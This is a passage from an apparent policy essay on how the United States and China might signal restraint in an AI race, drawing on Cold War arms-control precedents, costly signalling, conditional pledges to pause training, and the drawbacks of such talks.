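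Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is racing out of fear rather than to win. It expects Beijing to answer a given step 70% of the time if it is afraid, and to fake an answer 20% of the time if it is set on winning. An answer then raises Washington's estimate that Beijing is afraid to 70%, and silence lowers it to 20%. A second answered step would raise it to 89%, above the 74% confidence that the government in the assurance game needed before holding back. But a government that had faked one answer would probably fake the next, so later steps have to require bigger sacrifices than earlier ones.

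*What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, proposes an approach close to Osgood's. It recommends specific joint work, such as testing model safety and fighting cybercrime, and argues that each completed item adds to mutual trust. It also asks Washington to first stop presuming that China is hostile, which Osgood's method doesn't require.

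### Two tests from the Cold War

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed his speech in full. Within days Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he was halting production of strategic bombers, and the two governments signed an agreement to set up their first hotline. They signed the partial test ban in August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these months as an experiment in Osgood's method, and the sequence fits it well.

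Kennedy's halt was a weak signal by Kydd's standard. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could go on testing underground. The Soviet bombers were probably due to be phased out anyway. Both leaders had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier, and before Kennedy spoke they had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The halt probably made it easier for the two governments to do what they were already inclined to do, and it didn't stop either from building more missiles.

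The cuts of 1991 were much larger. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships and attack submarines, and he asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed that July had taken about nine years to negotiate. Thousands of warheads left service without a treaty, but there were no inspections, and American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

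Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their military purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. He also had an urgent reason to want Soviet warheads locked away, since hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Kydd credits the trust between the two sides to larger Soviet concessions, which had changed American minds in the years before Bush's offer. These included the withdrawal from Afghanistan, deep cuts in conventional forces and the INF Treaty, under which Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington.

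Neither case shows that a small gesture can change the mind of a government that wants to race. The 1991 exchange is still encouraging for AI, because fear of losing control of the weapons led both governments to act faster than they had in any negotiation. It suggests that parallel steps may suddenly become possible after an accident, and that governments would benefit from planning some in advance.

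### Signals and conditional pledges on AI

| Step | What a government set on racing would lose | What its rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Almost nothing | All of it |
| Make AI companies report serious incidents by law | Some secrecy | The law, and some of the reports |
| Hold back a finished model | Revenue, though its developers could still use the model | That nobody has released it |
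| Let outside inspectors into one large data centre | Some secrets | What happens at that site |
| Halt the largest training runs for three months | Progress at the frontier | Little, without inspectors |
| Switch off part of the national stock of chips | Progress and revenue | The idle chips, if inspectors can visit |

A rival would learn most from steps that it would need inspectors to see. A publicly announced pause that nobody could check would be easy to fake. A pause would also need a definition, and Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not settled whether pacing concerns models' abilities, the use of computing power or something else. Beijing learned little from the pauses that American companies announced in August and September, because those pauses were responses to security failures.

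A government's other actions can also undermine a signal. Chinese commentators already read American talk of slowing down as part of a plan to contain China, so a pause announced in the same week as tighter chip controls would probably confirm their suspicion.

A government that will not move first can make a conditional pledge. Congress could, for example, pass a law that caps the largest training runs but takes effect only once China adopts the same cap and admits inspectors. If China refused, American companies would lose nothing. The pledge removes the risk of being the only side to adopt a cap, though either side could still cheat later.

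An offer to pause if the other country does is weak evidence of goodwill when everyone expects a refusal, since a government bent on racing could make it for show. Refusing to make the offer is more revealing. Bessent said that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. If that is the only obstacle, he could promise to pause when they do. A Chinese official who says that China cannot slow down while America races could make the same promise. A government that refused to do so would have to explain whether it doubted the inspections or did not want the limit, and if it gave the second answer, it would be admitting deadlock.

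A conditional pledge needs to have few conditions. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. It has never come into force, because some of them never signed it and others, including the United States and China, never ratified it. A pledge between two countries with a fixed date for a response would avoid most of that problem. It might also get the technical work started, since the Center for American Progress thinks key groups may not engage with pacing until at least one government names it as a possibility.

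### What trying could cost

Leaked know-how is the most direct drawback. Besides the test methods that Sheehan discusses, an incident report can reveal what a model can do and how it did it. The two sides could limit notices to the harm done and the information needed to stop it, but a skilled reader would still learn something. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The drawback is easiest to accept when an incident is already affecting the other country, because that country's own investigators would find much of the same evidence.

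Talks can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Freeman and McFarland warn against mistaking China's willingness to negotiate a hotline for a wish to use one, because Beijing values such negotiations as a way to repair relations after a crisis. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the ban on biological weapons while it was expanding its own programme. In November Bessent called the understanding on military AI a major achievement, though VOA noted that it appeared in no written statement. The remedy is to give meetings and communiqués almost no weight as evidence, and not to cut intelligence work or defences because of them, though politicians who have staked their reputations on a summit may not do this.

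Beijing could also ask for chips in return for cooperating on safety. Karson and Koh say it has sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms, and they think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI about equally, so that neither sees taking part as a favour. Sheehan would reject any such bargain because he doubts that half-hearted safety work done as a concession would succeed. China would also keep any chips it had bought if the safety work stopped. Offering chips may not win much from China anyway, since Bessent says it has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

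Sheehan's rule makes good sense for test methods and incident warnings, which benefit both sides without requiring concessions from either. It is harder to defend for a verified limit on training, because China would be accepting second place for as long as the limit lasted. Chip controls are China's main stated grievance, so an American negotiator who could never discuss them would have little to offer.

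The last drawback is delay while a rival catches up. Talks don't slow any laboratory, so they don't reduce a country's lead unless its government slows its companies as a signal or puts off its own safety rules until the other side agrees. A government can limit the loss from a slowdown by publishing an end date in advance. Three months at half pace would shorten the United States' lead by a month and a half if China kept to full pace, and by about three weeks if China slowed to three-quarters. However, a government that had misjudged its lead might discover the mistake only after losing it. Putting off domestic rules is harder to justify, because a duty to test models and report accidents protects the country that imposes it even if its rival never does the same.
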